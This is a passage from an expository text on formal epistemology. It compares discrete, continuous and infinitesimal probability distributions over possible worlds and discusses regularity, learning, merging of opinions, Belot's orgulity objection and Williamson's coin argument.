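Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution meets this condition exactly when the interpretations that are not separating have total probability zero. The condition therefore conflicts with the strongest form of regularity, which requires positive probability for every satisfiable sentence. Suppose the language has a name for only one individual, Ann. The sentence "Ann is F, but something is not F" is true in a world where Ann is F and some nameless thing is not, so its probability must be positive under the strongest form. But under the Gaifman condition, the probability that something is not F equals the probability that some named thing is not F. Since Ann is the only named thing, the sentence has the same probability as "Ann is F, but Ann is not F", which is zero.

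Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken regularity. OBL doesn't require a choice between the two, because everything in it has a name. Every countably additive distribution over its worlds therefore satisfies the Gaifman condition for sentences about those worlds.

The reason for wanting both properties is that they let an agent confirm general laws. "Everything is F" implies that the first n named things are F, so

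P(everything is F | the first n are F) = P(everything is F) ÷ P(the first n are F)

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator, so the ratio tends to 1 if the numerator is positive. If the numerator is zero, the ratio is zero however many instances the agent sees. Hutter and colleagues prove that an agent can in this way confirm every universal sentence that has a separating model if and only if the agent meets both their conditions.

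The finite-heads agent starts with a degree of belief of 0.5 that every toss lands tails. This rises to 0.8 after one tail, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. An agent with the fair-coin distribution would still give that hypothesis probability zero after a million tails.

### Learning which world is actual

Now suppose an agent with a discrete distribution P observes more and more of the actual world w, which has positive weight m. Let Eₙ be everything it has observed after n steps. Since Eₙ is true in w,

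P(w | Eₙ) = m ÷ P(Eₙ)

More data never raise P(Eₙ), so the agent's degree of belief in w never falls. If the data eventually rule out each of the other worlds, that degree of belief tends to 1. For any small positive ε, some finite set of worlds has a total weight of at least 1 − ε. After enough steps, the data have ruled out all of these except w, so P(Eₙ) is at most m + ε and the degree of belief in w is at least m/(m + ε), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks. For example, if m is 0.001, the agent believes in w to degree 0.99 once the other surviving worlds have a total weight of about 0.00001.

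If other worlds also fit all the data the agent will ever get, the limit is m divided by the total weight of all the worlds that fit. For example, an agent that sees only the odd-numbered tosses may never find out about the even-numbered ones.

The weight m also limits how often the agent can be badly surprised. P(Eₙ) is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each result just before seeing it, and this product never falls below m. If m is 0.001, the agent can have given a probability of 1/2 or less to at most nine results, since ten would bring the product to 1/1024 or below.

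Before it sees any data, the agent is certain that the actual world has positive weight. So if it expects to see every toss, it is certain that it will eventually predict almost every later result with near certainty. By contrast, an agent that thinks the coin is fair expects to give each result probability 1/2 for ever. An agent with a discrete distribution can therefore regard the coin as unpredictable for now, but it cannot believe that the coin will stay unpredictable.

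An agent with a discrete distribution may expect to wait a very long time before the tosses become predictable. Suppose an agent divides weight 1/2 equally among the series that have only tails after toss 10, weight 1/4 among those that have only tails after toss 100, weight 1/8 among those that have only tails after toss 1000, and so on. It treats the first ten tosses almost exactly as fair. After toss 10, it believes to a degree of about 1/2 that only tails will follow. Once a head refutes this, the agent goes back to treating the coin as fair until toss 100, when the same thing happens. If the coin really is fair, this agent is wrong about the distant future at every stage, but its forecasts for the next toss are poor only for a short while after tosses 10, 100, 1000 and so on. For an agent that only needs good forecasts, this is a minor drawback of a discrete distribution.

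The argument does not apply when tosses are actions with their own likelihoods, as in DS, because the worlds then do not determine the results.

### Hypotheses and worlds

Statisticians usually spread a discrete prior (the distribution an agent starts with) over hypotheses rather than worlds. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. Each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After seven heads and three tails the odds are 16 to 1, so the agent believes to degree 0.94 that the coin favours heads.

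This agent is certain that it will learn which way the coin is biased. Its forecast for the next toss will then settle near 2/3 or 1/3, so it will never be nearly certain how the next toss will land. Both hypotheses give any pattern of n tosses a probability of at most (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so every world has probability zero. The agent's distribution is discrete over the two hypotheses and continuous over worlds, and the agent can learn the bias while believing that the tosses will always be random.

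The distribution over worlds is discrete only if each hypothesis with positive probability is itself discrete over worlds, for example because it is a rule that fixes the result of every toss. Regularity for sentences requires positive weight on each of countably many hypotheses, but these need not be discrete. Hutter and colleagues show that a distribution gives positive probability to every sentence with a separating model exactly when it is a weighted average of distributions, one for each such sentence, where each distribution has positive weight and gives its sentence probability one. In Theorem 40, the average is discrete because each of these distributions puts all its probability on one world, but many of them could equally be continuous.

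An agent can also come close to a hypothesis it gave probability zero. Suppose it gives positive probability to every rational number between 0 and 1 as the coin's chance of heads, but the true chance is 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is irrational. The agent's probability for 1/√2 stays at zero, but as the tosses accumulate, its probability concentrates on rational numbers near 1/√2.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports the general result, which David Freedman proved in 1963. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, the agent's beliefs almost surely converge to the true chances exactly when its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but makes the agent converge to the second when the first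 generates the data. With other priors, the agent converges to the truth whichever hypothesis is true.

Nearby biases lead to similar forecasts, so an agent that is nearly right about the bias predicts nearly as well as one that is exactly right. This doesn't hold for worlds, because two series of tosses can agree on the first million results and disagree on every one after that.

### When the actual world has weight zero

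Suppose the finite-heads agent watches the series HTHTHT…, which has weight zero. Every pattern it sees has positive probability, so it can always condition on what it has seen. But each time it sees a head and then a tail, it believes to degree 8/9 that there will be no more heads, and gives the next toss a 1/12 probability of landing heads. The next toss always lands heads, so the agent makes the same mistake every two tosses and never improves.

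A series like this exists for every agent that has a forecast after each finite pattern, whatever the agent's distribution. Suppose each toss lands heads if the agent's forecast gives heads a probability below 1/2, and tails otherwise. The agent then gives each result a probability of at most 1/2 when forecasting it, so it gives the first n results together at most 1/2ⁿ and the whole series zero. This is Cantor's diagonal argument again, with the agent's forecasts in place of the list.

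The agent's forecasts for this series are also badly calibrated, meaning they do not match the frequencies. For example, heads came up on every toss where the agent gave heads less than 1/2. Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) argues that every Bayesian forecaster (one that updates by conditioning) is certain of being calibrated but fails to be on a typical series, in a sense of "typical" explained below.

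### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two agents with different beliefs will come to agree. Let the agents' beliefs be P and Q, two countably additive distributions over sequences of results, and suppose that Q gives probability zero to every proposition to which P gives probability zero. If both agents condition on the same growing data, then with probability one according to Q, the largest difference between their degrees of belief in any measurable proposition, including propositions about the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero.

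Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, point out that Q can represent either a second agent or the actual chances that generate the data. On the second reading, the theorem guarantees that P's forecasts become accurate. They also prove a converse, that if P gives every finite pattern positive probability and merges with Q, then Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero.

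The learning argument is the special case in which Q puts all its probability on the actual world, so the condition is that P gives that world positive weight. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the same idea to repeated games in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategies that the other players are actually using. Such a player learns to predict the others' behaviour, and if all players do this and respond as well as they can, their play comes close to an equilibrium. A strategy can involve chance, so a player can have a grain of truth without giving positive weight to any single course of events.

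Two agents with discrete distributions and the same support are certain to merge if they see every result, since both become convinced of the same world. But neither can merge with an agent that has the fair-coin distribution. Whatever the data, the discrete agents give their support probability one and the fair-coin agent gives it probability zero, so the largest difference between their probabilities is always 1. Their forecasts for the next toss may still agree nearly all the time, as the agent that expects tails after toss 10, 100 or 1000 shows. Practical agreement therefore requires much less than merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense.

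The work of Pomatto and colleagues also shows that discrete distributions conflict with Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference. The axioms require that any proposition can be divided in any proportion. For example, an agent that believes A to degree 0.6 must believe some proposition stronger than A to degree 0.3. A world with positive weight cannot be divided, so no agent with a discrete distribution satisfies the axioms. The requirement is natural for agents that think they can always toss another fair coin, but an agent with a discrete distribution over endless series cannot believe this.

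### Belot's objection

Belot tests agents with questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a series contains only finitely many heads. The finite-heads agent is certain that it does, an agent with the fair-coin distribution is certain that it does not, and neither will change its mind. A more open-minded agent might give each distribution a weight of 1/2. A long run of tails then raises its degree of belief that heads will stop, and a new head lowers it.

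Suppose heads come up on tosses 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with each gap roughly twice as long as the last:

| Tosses seen | Latest result | Degree of belief that heads will stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.43 |
| 2 | Tails | 0.53 |
| 3 | Heads | 0.16 |
| 6 | Tails | 0.502 |
| 7 | Heads | 0.01 |
| 14 | Tails | just over 0.5 |
| 15 | Heads | 0.00005 |

An agent has an open mind about whether heads will stop if, at any point, further data could raise its degree of belief that they will stop to 1/2 or above, and other data could bring it below 1/2. Belot proves that for any such agent there is a series in which heads never stop, but the agent's degree of belief that they will stop goes above 1/2 before every new head. Agents with closed minds do no better, because there are always series about which they are permanently wrong.

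By a general convergence theorem, every countably additive agent nevertheless gives probability one to the proposition that its degree of belief that heads will stop will tend to 1 if they do and to 0 if they do not. Belot objects that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". An agent may know that many series would prevent this convergence, but under the theory it must give probability zero to the proposition that one of them will occur.

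Belot adds that such series are typical, in a sense we can explain with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite string of results to a growing series. A set of series is *residual* if the second player can always make the final series fall in the set, and its complement is then *meagre*. On every turn, the second player can add enough tails to raise the open-minded agent's belief above 1/2 and then a head to bring it back down. The series that never let the agent settle therefore form a residual set.

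The support of a discrete distribution is meagre, because the second player in the Banach-Mazur game can list its members and rule out the nth one on turn n. So an agent with a discrete distribution gives probability zero to a residual set of worlds. But Belot notes that every countably additive distribution on such a space does the same, so continuous distributions are no more open-minded by this standard.

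Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that residual sets are a poor guide to what an agent should take seriously. They read Belot as requiring that an agent never give probability one to a meagre set and, more strongly, that it give every meagre set probability zero. For a fair coin, the law of large numbers gives probability one to the set of series where the proportion of heads tends to 1/2, and this set is meagre. The series where the proportion of heads repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 form a residual set. An agent that met the stronger condition would have to be certain of these swings, and no data could change its mind. Belot's own remark about residual sets implies that no countably additive distribution on this space satisfies either condition.

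Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot does not endorse these conditions. They compare his argument with de Finetti's case against making countable additivity compulsory. Their reading seems better, since Belot mainly objects to what the theory forbids, and that objection does not depend on calling any series typical. Choosing a better distribution is unlikely to answer it. If the agent in the table gave positive weight to the series with heads on tosses 1, 3, 7, 15, …, it would learn to recognise that series. But other series would defeat the new distribution, and the agent would be just as certain of not meeting them.

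Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, proposes giving up countable additivity, which the convergence theorem needs. In Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues describe it, an agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under one, every finite stretch of tosses looks as if it came from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, but the long-run proportion of heads is one in ten. Under the other, the two proportions are swapped. When the agent sees mostly heads, it becomes confident that the long-run proportion is one in ten. But if that is the proportion, the agent will eventually see mostly tails and become confident, wrongly, that it is nine in ten.

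Cisewski and colleagues object that this agent isn't really humble. At every stage it is certain that the coin's behaviour has yet to change, and so it is confident that its current opinion is right. Gong and colleagues add in *Deceptive Credences* that such supposedly modest beliefs can make an agent certain of a falsehood. In any case, Elga's proposal does not help an agent with a discrete distribution, since every discrete distribution is countably additive.

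How much of the objection remains depends on the question the agent asks. *Pride and Probability* shows that agents converge to the truth on typical series for several natural classes of questions that are close enough to being continuous. But every sufficiently complex class also contains questions on which agents typically fail to do so.

Cisewski and colleagues suggest judging an agent's modesty by whether shared evidence can resolve its disagreements with others. If two agents give probability zero to different propositions, each can move to a weighted average of both distributions, even one that puts 99 per cent of the weight on its own distribution and 1 per cent on the other's. Both averages then give probability zero to the same propositions, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the two agents expect their opinions to merge as they share more evidence.

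If two agents have discrete distributions, any average that gives both positive weight is also discrete, and its support contains both of theirs. The same holds for countably many agents. But an agent that gives even 1 per cent weight to a colleague with the fair-coin distribution no longer has a discrete distribution. Nor can an agent give positive weight to every possible colleague. If each series of tosses had a colleague certain of it, the agent would have to give every world positive weight, which is impossible when there are uncountably many worlds.

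## Would infinitely small probabilities let every world count?

The counting argument works for real numbers but not for infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. Some number systems larger than the real numbers contain them. If ε is an infinitesimal, any finite number of worlds with weight ε have a total weight below 1, so the argument doesn't limit how many worlds can have that weight.

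By assigning an infinitesimal probability to each endless series of tosses, an agent could treat a coin as fair and still consider an endless run of heads more probable than a contradiction. Wenmackers (2024) finds it odd that standard probability theory drops this distinction even in purely theoretical work.

### Hyperreal numbers

In the 1960s Abraham Robinson proved that the real numbers can be extended to a system, the hyperreal numbers, that contains infinitesimals. As Easwaran explains the proof, we start with all true statements about the real numbers that quantify only over numbers, not sets of numbers. We then add a new name c, the statement c > 0, and the statement c < r for every positive real number r. Any finite selection of these statements is true if c names a small enough positive real number. By the compactness theorem for first-order logic, some system makes all of them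 true, and in that system c names an infinitesimal.

The usual rules of arithmetic still hold, so ε/2 is a smaller infinitesimal than ε, and 1/ε is infinitely large. Every hyperreal between 0 and 1 is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. For example, the standard part of 0.5 + 3ε is 0.5.

Once infinitely small numbers are allowed, a set of numbers with an upper bound may have no least upper bound. If ε is positive and infinitely small, the numbers ε, 2ε, 3ε, … are all below 1, but they have no least upper bound. For any upper bound b, every (n + 1)ε is at most b, so every nε is at most b − ε, which is a smaller upper bound. This matters for adding up worlds, because the usual sum of infinitely many weights is the least upper bound of the finite sums.

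In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg gave every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability. Their distribution is finitely additive, and the probability it gives to any set that has a length is infinitely close to that length. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis both suggested in 1980 that such distributions could represent the beliefs of an agent that gives every possibility a probability above zero.

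### Adding up all the worlds

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, defend a theory that makes four demands:

- Regularity: every proposition that is true in some world has positive probability.
- Totality: every set of worlds has a probability.
- Perfect additivity: the probability of any union of sets that share no worlds is the sum of their probabilities, even if there are uncountably many sets.
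- Equal weights: a distribution can treat all worlds alike, however many there are.

The modeller starts by giving each world a positive real weight. For any finite selection λ of worlds, the probability of A within λ is an ordinary fraction:

P(A | λ) = (total weight of the worlds in λ where A is true) ÷ (total weight of λ)

P(A) is the limit of these fractions as the selections grow to include all worlds. An ordinary limit may not exist, so Benci and colleagues use an *ultrafilter*, which determines which properties hold for "almost all" finite selections. Exactly one of a property and its negation holds for almost all selections. If two properties each hold for almost all selections, so does their conjunction, and so does anything they imply. The ultrafilter must also be chosen so that each world belongs to almost all selections, which guarantees regularity.

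Two quantities that depend on λ have the same limit if they are equal for almost all λ. The limits are hyperreal numbers. The sum of infinitely many weights is defined in the same way, as the limit of the sums over finite selections, and it always exists. This gives

P(A) = (sum of the weights of all worlds where A is true) ÷ (sum of the weights of all worlds)

This is the original method of adding up worlds, but without a limit on how many can count. If every world has weight 1, the weights have no total in OBL, but here they add up to an infinitely large number, and each world has an infinitesimal share of it.

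In the whole-number lottery, suppose every ticket has weight 1 and almost all selections consist of the first n tickets, for some n. Let α be the limit of n. Each ticket then has probability 1/α. Given that one of the first three tickets wins, the probability that it is ticket 1 is (1/α) ÷ (3/α) = 1/3. The first n tickets include n/2 even ones if n is even and (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The probability of an even number is therefore 1/2 if almost all n are even under the ultrafilter, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if almost all are odd.

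Familiar sums change slightly. The first n of the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so all of them add up to 1 − 1/2^α instead of 1.

Perfect additivity is weaker than it sounds, because the theory defines the infinite sum so that the probabilities add up. Countable additivity in the usual sense still fails. If we replace each probability in the lottery with its standard part, every ticket has probability zero, but the total is 1. For coin tosses with infinitesimal weights, the standard parts form a finitely additive distribution on all sets of worlds that gives each world probability zero. If the continuum hypothesis is true, Banach and Kuratowski's theorem implies that this distribution isn't countably additive.

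Equal weights also don't guarantee a fair coin. Under some ultrafilters, nine worlds in ten start with heads in almost all selections, so the first toss has a 0.9 probability of heads. To make the coin fair, a modeller must require that, for every n, almost all selections contain each pattern of n tosses equally often. Some ultrafilter meets this requirement, because we can balance any finite selection by adding more worlds. Each pattern of n tosses then has probability exactly 1/2ⁿ, and each world has the same infinitesimal probability.

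### Williamson's coin

Timothy Williamson's 2007 argument concerns two propositions about a fair coin:

- A: every toss lands heads.
- B: every toss after the first lands heads.

A is true if B is true and the first toss lands heads. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = P(B)/2. But Williamson holds that A and B describe physically identical processes, one of which starts a second later, so P(A) = P(B). Then P(A) = P(A)/2, so P(A) = 0. The argument uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it applies to hyperreal numbers too.

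Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that the two propositions differ in structure. A is true in one world, HHHH…, while B is true in two, HHHH… and THHH…. If each world has probability ε, A has probability ε and B has probability 2ε, as independence requires. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson’s Coin-Flipping Argument*, adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg's distribution already showed that this is consistent, since the binary digits of a point between 0 and 1 behave like tosses of a fair coin.

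This reply shows that fairness and independence do not force P(A) to be zero. It is less successful against Williamson's second version, which adds another fair coin whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. Let C be the proposition that the second coin always lands heads. C seems as likely as A, since it shouldn't matter when the tossing starts, and as likely as B, since B and C concern tosses made at the same moments. Howson again objects that B covers two series. But once each world specifies the results of both coins, A, B and C are all true in uncountably many worlds, so counting worlds no longer distinguishes them.

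Because P(B) is twice P(A), P(C) must differ from at least one of them. Benci and colleagues reply that infinitesimal probabilities depend on the chosen set of worlds and on how those worlds represent the tosses. Williamson's equality is between probabilities in two models, one that starts with the first toss and one that starts with the second. They see no reason why B and C must be equally likely within a single model.

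Howson also considers a coin that someone has always been tossing and will never stop tossing. "Heads from now on" is half as likely as "heads from the next toss on", although shifting the time by one toss turns each into the other. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, restates the argument in terms of such shifts and still rejects it. He holds that shifting a series of tosses in time changes its probability, but only by an infinitesimal amount. That is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict experimental results. But regularity was supposed to fit intuitions about infinitely unlikely events, and here it conflicts with one of them.

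### Rotating a dartboard

The conflict with symmetry arises even without endless time. In *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, Parker draws spokes on a dartboard at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3, … radians, like the points on a circle in Hoek's rotation example. Let R be the set of all points on these spokes. No two spokes coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Turning R by one radian therefore gives R without its first spoke.

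A regular distribution must give R a higher probability than this copy, because the points missing from the copy have positive probability. The proof requires only finite additivity and the rule that adding something positive makes a value larger, so it applies to hyperreal numbers and many other kinds of values.

A defender of regularity might say that R should be more probable than the copy because it contains an extra spoke. Parker answers that the problem also arises for sets that do not overlap. Turning R forward by half a radian produces the same set as turning the copy back by half a radian, with spokes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, … radians. This set shares no spoke with R or the copy. If both turns preserved probability, R and the copy would be equally likely. Regularity rules that out, so at least one turn changes the probability.

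Parker concludes that regular chances can't come from physical laws that treat all directions alike. An agent with regular degrees of belief also can't be indifferent to how the board is turned, no matter how little it knows about the thrower. Benci and colleagues accept that regularity limits symmetry, but show that some symmetry can be kept. For example, the probability of an interval of rational numbers can still be largely proportional to its length.

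Someone who prefers discrete distributions can't use this objection against infinitesimals. A discrete distribution can't give the same positive weight to every rotation of a point, so it violates the symmetry by real rather than infinitesimal amounts unless all its weight is on the centre of the board. The usual continuous distribution for the dartboard respects the symmetry.

### Which infinitesimal?

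Suppose an endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability. Alan Hájek and Easwaran object that nothing singles out a particular infinitesimal as that probability.

A natural way to calculate the probability that every ordinary toss lands heads does not work. Easwaran imagines that the tosses continue up to an infinitely large whole number N. A run of N heads should have probability 1/2ᴺ, and it includes heads on every ordinary toss, so this probability is at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal ε, some infinitely large N makes 1/2ᴺ greater than ε. The probability would therefore have to exceed every infinitesimal yet be smaller than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number does both.

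Easwaran argues that the calculation mixes two models. The formula 1/2ᴺ comes from a model that cannot describe the set of ordinary whole numbers, so that model gives no probability for heads on exactly the ordinary tosses. Benci and colleagues can give both this event and the run of N heads a probability in a single larger model, but the run's probability is then smaller than 1/2ᴺ.

Easwaran also argues that no physical agent has hyperreal degrees of belief. According to Benci and colleagues, the argument assumes that an agent's degrees of belief depend entirely on physical facts and that real numbers can describe all physical quantities. They reply that some physical models use hyperreal numbers, and that a theory of probability should also cover thought experiments.

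In 2018 Alexander Pruss examined how much of the arbitrariness objection survives. One version holds that nobody can specify a hyperreal number system, because proofs that such systems exist rely on the axiom of choice. That is false, since Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined a particular system in 2004. But Pruss showed that the infinitesimal values remain arbitrary even within a given system. Write each probability as its standard part plus an infinitesimal remainder, then double all the remainders:

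0.5 + 3ε becomes 0.5 + 6ε, and ε becomes 2ε

The new distribution is still finitely additive and regular, and it ranks all propositions in the same order. It also leads to the same choices between bets with finitely many real payoffs. So no comparison or choice of this kind could reveal whether an agent's degree of belief in an endless run of heads is ε or 2ε.

The limits of Benci and colleagues do determine the value once the modeller has chosen an ultrafilter, but that choice is arbitrary too, and it can make more than an infinitesimal difference. According to Benci and colleagues, Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, found a set of whole numbers whose probability can be infinitely close to any rational number between 0 and 1, depending on the ultrafilter. Kremer was responding to Wenmackers and Horsten, who had said that a different ultrafilter changes a lottery's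 probabilities only infinitesimally.

Benci and colleagues suggest considering all the distributions that fit a description such as "a fair lottery", and treating as settled only what they agree on. OBL similarly represents an agent's uncertainty with a set of distributions. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to totality, because an agent represented by all the distributions has no single degree of belief in Kremer's set, even though each distribution gives it a probability.

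The choice also matters for comparing scientific theories by how probable they make the actual course of history. Elga (2003), in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature*, points out that many systems of laws give that course of history chance zero, and argues that infinitesimals do not solve the problem. Benci and colleagues disagree. Suppose one theory puts the long-run frequency of heads at 1/10, and another puts it only somewhere between 1/20 and 1/2. If we condition the same regular distribution on each theory, any series that fits the first theory is more probable given that theory, because it is true in fewer worlds than the second. This works when one theory implies the other, but not when the theories exclude each other.

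### More worlds than numbers

Hájek describes the debate as an arms race. Real-valued probabilities can't be regular if there are uncountably many worlds, so defenders of regularity use hyperreal numbers. Critics then introduce a set of worlds too large for those numbers, defenders find a larger number system, and so on.

Pruss proved in 2013 that the critic can answer any choice of number system with a larger set of worlds. If there are more worlds than numbers in the system, no distribution with values in it can be both regular and defined on all sets of worlds. Mancosu and Massas proved that this is also impossible if there are exactly as many worlds as numbers.

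Their proof adapts a result that Ernst Zermelo published in 1904. Suppose there are no more numbers than worlds, so that we can label each number with a different world. We start with the empty set of worlds. Its probability is a number labeled with some world, and we add that world to the set. By regularity, the larger set has a higher probability, which is labeled with a new world, so we add that one too. After infinitely many steps, we take all the worlds added so far and continue. The probability rises at every step, so there is always another new world to add. But the worlds must run out, so no such distribution exists.

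This already affects coin tosses. A common way to build hyperreal numbers uses infinite sequences of real numbers and produces exactly as many hyperreals as there are real numbers. There are also exactly that many infinite series of tosses, so these hyperreals can't give a positive probability to every nonempty set of series. Mancosu and Massas give an exact condition that holds if the generalized continuum hypothesis is true (no size lies between that of an infinite set and that of the collection of its subsets). Some hyperreal system with κ numbers, where κ is an infinite size, allows a total and regular distribution if and only if there are fewer than κ worlds. If only finite sets of worlds and their complements need a probability, a countable number system with infinitesimals is enough, even for uncountably many worlds.

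Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that we can use different number systems for different purposes. We can keep using whole numbers to count finite collections even though they can't be used to count infinite ones. Likewise, a modeller can first decide which worlds to consider and then choose a large enough hyperreal system. Hofweber reports that such a system always exists and that, for any given real-valued distribution, it can be chosen to allow a regular distribution that differs only infinitesimally.

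Hájek objects that such a theory would look very different from Kolmogorov's. Hofweber answers that the axioms need only two changes: additivity becomes finite, and the distribution takes its values in a number system suited to the set of worlds. This seems right. In OBL, for instance, the language determines the worlds before anyone assigns weights, so the modeller knows how many numbers the distribution needs.

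### Must one number carry every distinction?

The proposal assumes that if an agent finds one proposition more likely than another, it must give the first a higher number. Easwaran calls this kind of assumption the numerical fallacy, because the set of worlds and the agent's conditional probabilities can represent distinctions too. Easwaran suggests two rules, either of which would do:

- p is more likely than q if P(p) > P(q), or if p is true in every world where q is true and in some others.
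- p is more likely than q if P(p | p or q) > P(q | p or q).

Either rule ranks an endless run of heads above a contradiction. An agent that gives the run probability zero can also accept a free ticket that pays out if every toss lands heads. The ticket's expected value is zero, but the agent might win and cannot lose.

The first rule handles Williamson's two coins better than infinitesimals do. B is more likely than A, because B is true in every world where A is and in some others. C is neither more nor less likely than either of them. Hyperreal numbers can't represent this pattern, because any two of them are equal or one is larger, so C would have to be more or less likely than at least one of A and B. Real numbers can't represent it either, because they give A and B the same probability.

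Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to both rules as definitions of "more likely". Suppose a point is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and an agent finds any two intervals of equal length equally likely if both include their endpoints. The agent then finds the intervals from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 0.9 equally likely. If we remove the point 0.2 from the first interval, a regular agent should find it less likely than the second. But both rules fail to rank them, because each interval still has probability 0.1, each has probability 1/2 given that the point is in one of them, and neither contains the other.

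Easwaran could reply that the original intervals are not exactly equally likely either, and that neither is more likely than the other, which is how Easwaran treats B and C. Alternatively, Thong suggests keeping the rules as sufficient but not necessary conditions for "more likely".

Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves a more general result. The following four claims cannot all be true:

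1. Rational degrees of belief are real numbers.
2. A rational agent is more confident in p than in q exactly when suitable relations hold between the sets of worlds, between its degrees of belief (conditional or not), or both.
3. If an agent's degree of belief in p given "p or q" is higher than its degree of belief in q given "p or q", it is more confident in p than in q.
4. There are two particular, different ways of ranking the events in a whole-number lottery, each of which some rational agent could have.

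Such claims might conflict. Suppose one agent finds odd and even numbers equally likely, while another finds odd numbers very slightly more likely because 1 comes before 2, 3 before 4, and so on. Both agents give each set probability 1/2, and neither set contains the other. If the agents' real-valued conditional probabilities also agree, then under claim 2 nothing explains why they rank the sets differently.

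A defender of infinitesimals can give up claim 1 and represent the second agent's preference as an infinitesimal difference. Someone who thinks that only one ranking is rational can give up claim 4, but would have to explain what is wrong with the other ranking. Claim 3 is harder to reject, because comparing two propositions on the assumption that one of them is true seems a fair test of which is more likely. Weakening claim 2 in the way Thong suggested in 2023 gives up the least. The model can then represent an agent's ranking of propositions separately, which fits Easwaran's view that numbers don't have to represent everything.

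### Infinitesimal and discrete distributions compared

| | Discrete distribution | Regular infinitesimal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with positive weight | At most countably many | All |
| Does every set have a probability? | Yes, and the weights determine it | It can, but the value may depend on the ultrafilter |
| When is conditioning on E defined? | If E is true in some world of the support | If E is true in any world |

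With infinitesimals, an agent is certain only of what is true in every world, so certainty has an accessible set, as it does for discrete distributions. But the agent may still be unable to learn which world is actual. If it gives each series of tosses probability ε, then after n tosses its degree of belief in the actual series is 2ⁿ × ε, which is still infinitesimal. More generally, Easwaran points out that evidence with a positive real probability can never raise an infinitesimal probability to a real one. An agent with a discrete distribution can learn which world is actual if that world has positive weight.

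Infinitesimals let an agent update on every possible piece of evidence, but unlike discrete distributions, they do not guarantee conglomerability. Suppose every ticket has probability 1/α in the earlier example of two lotteries that produce the whole numbers m and n. Learning that m = 5 then raises the agent's degree of belief that n is larger to 1 − 5/α, and learning that n = 5 raises its degree of belief that m is larger to the same value.
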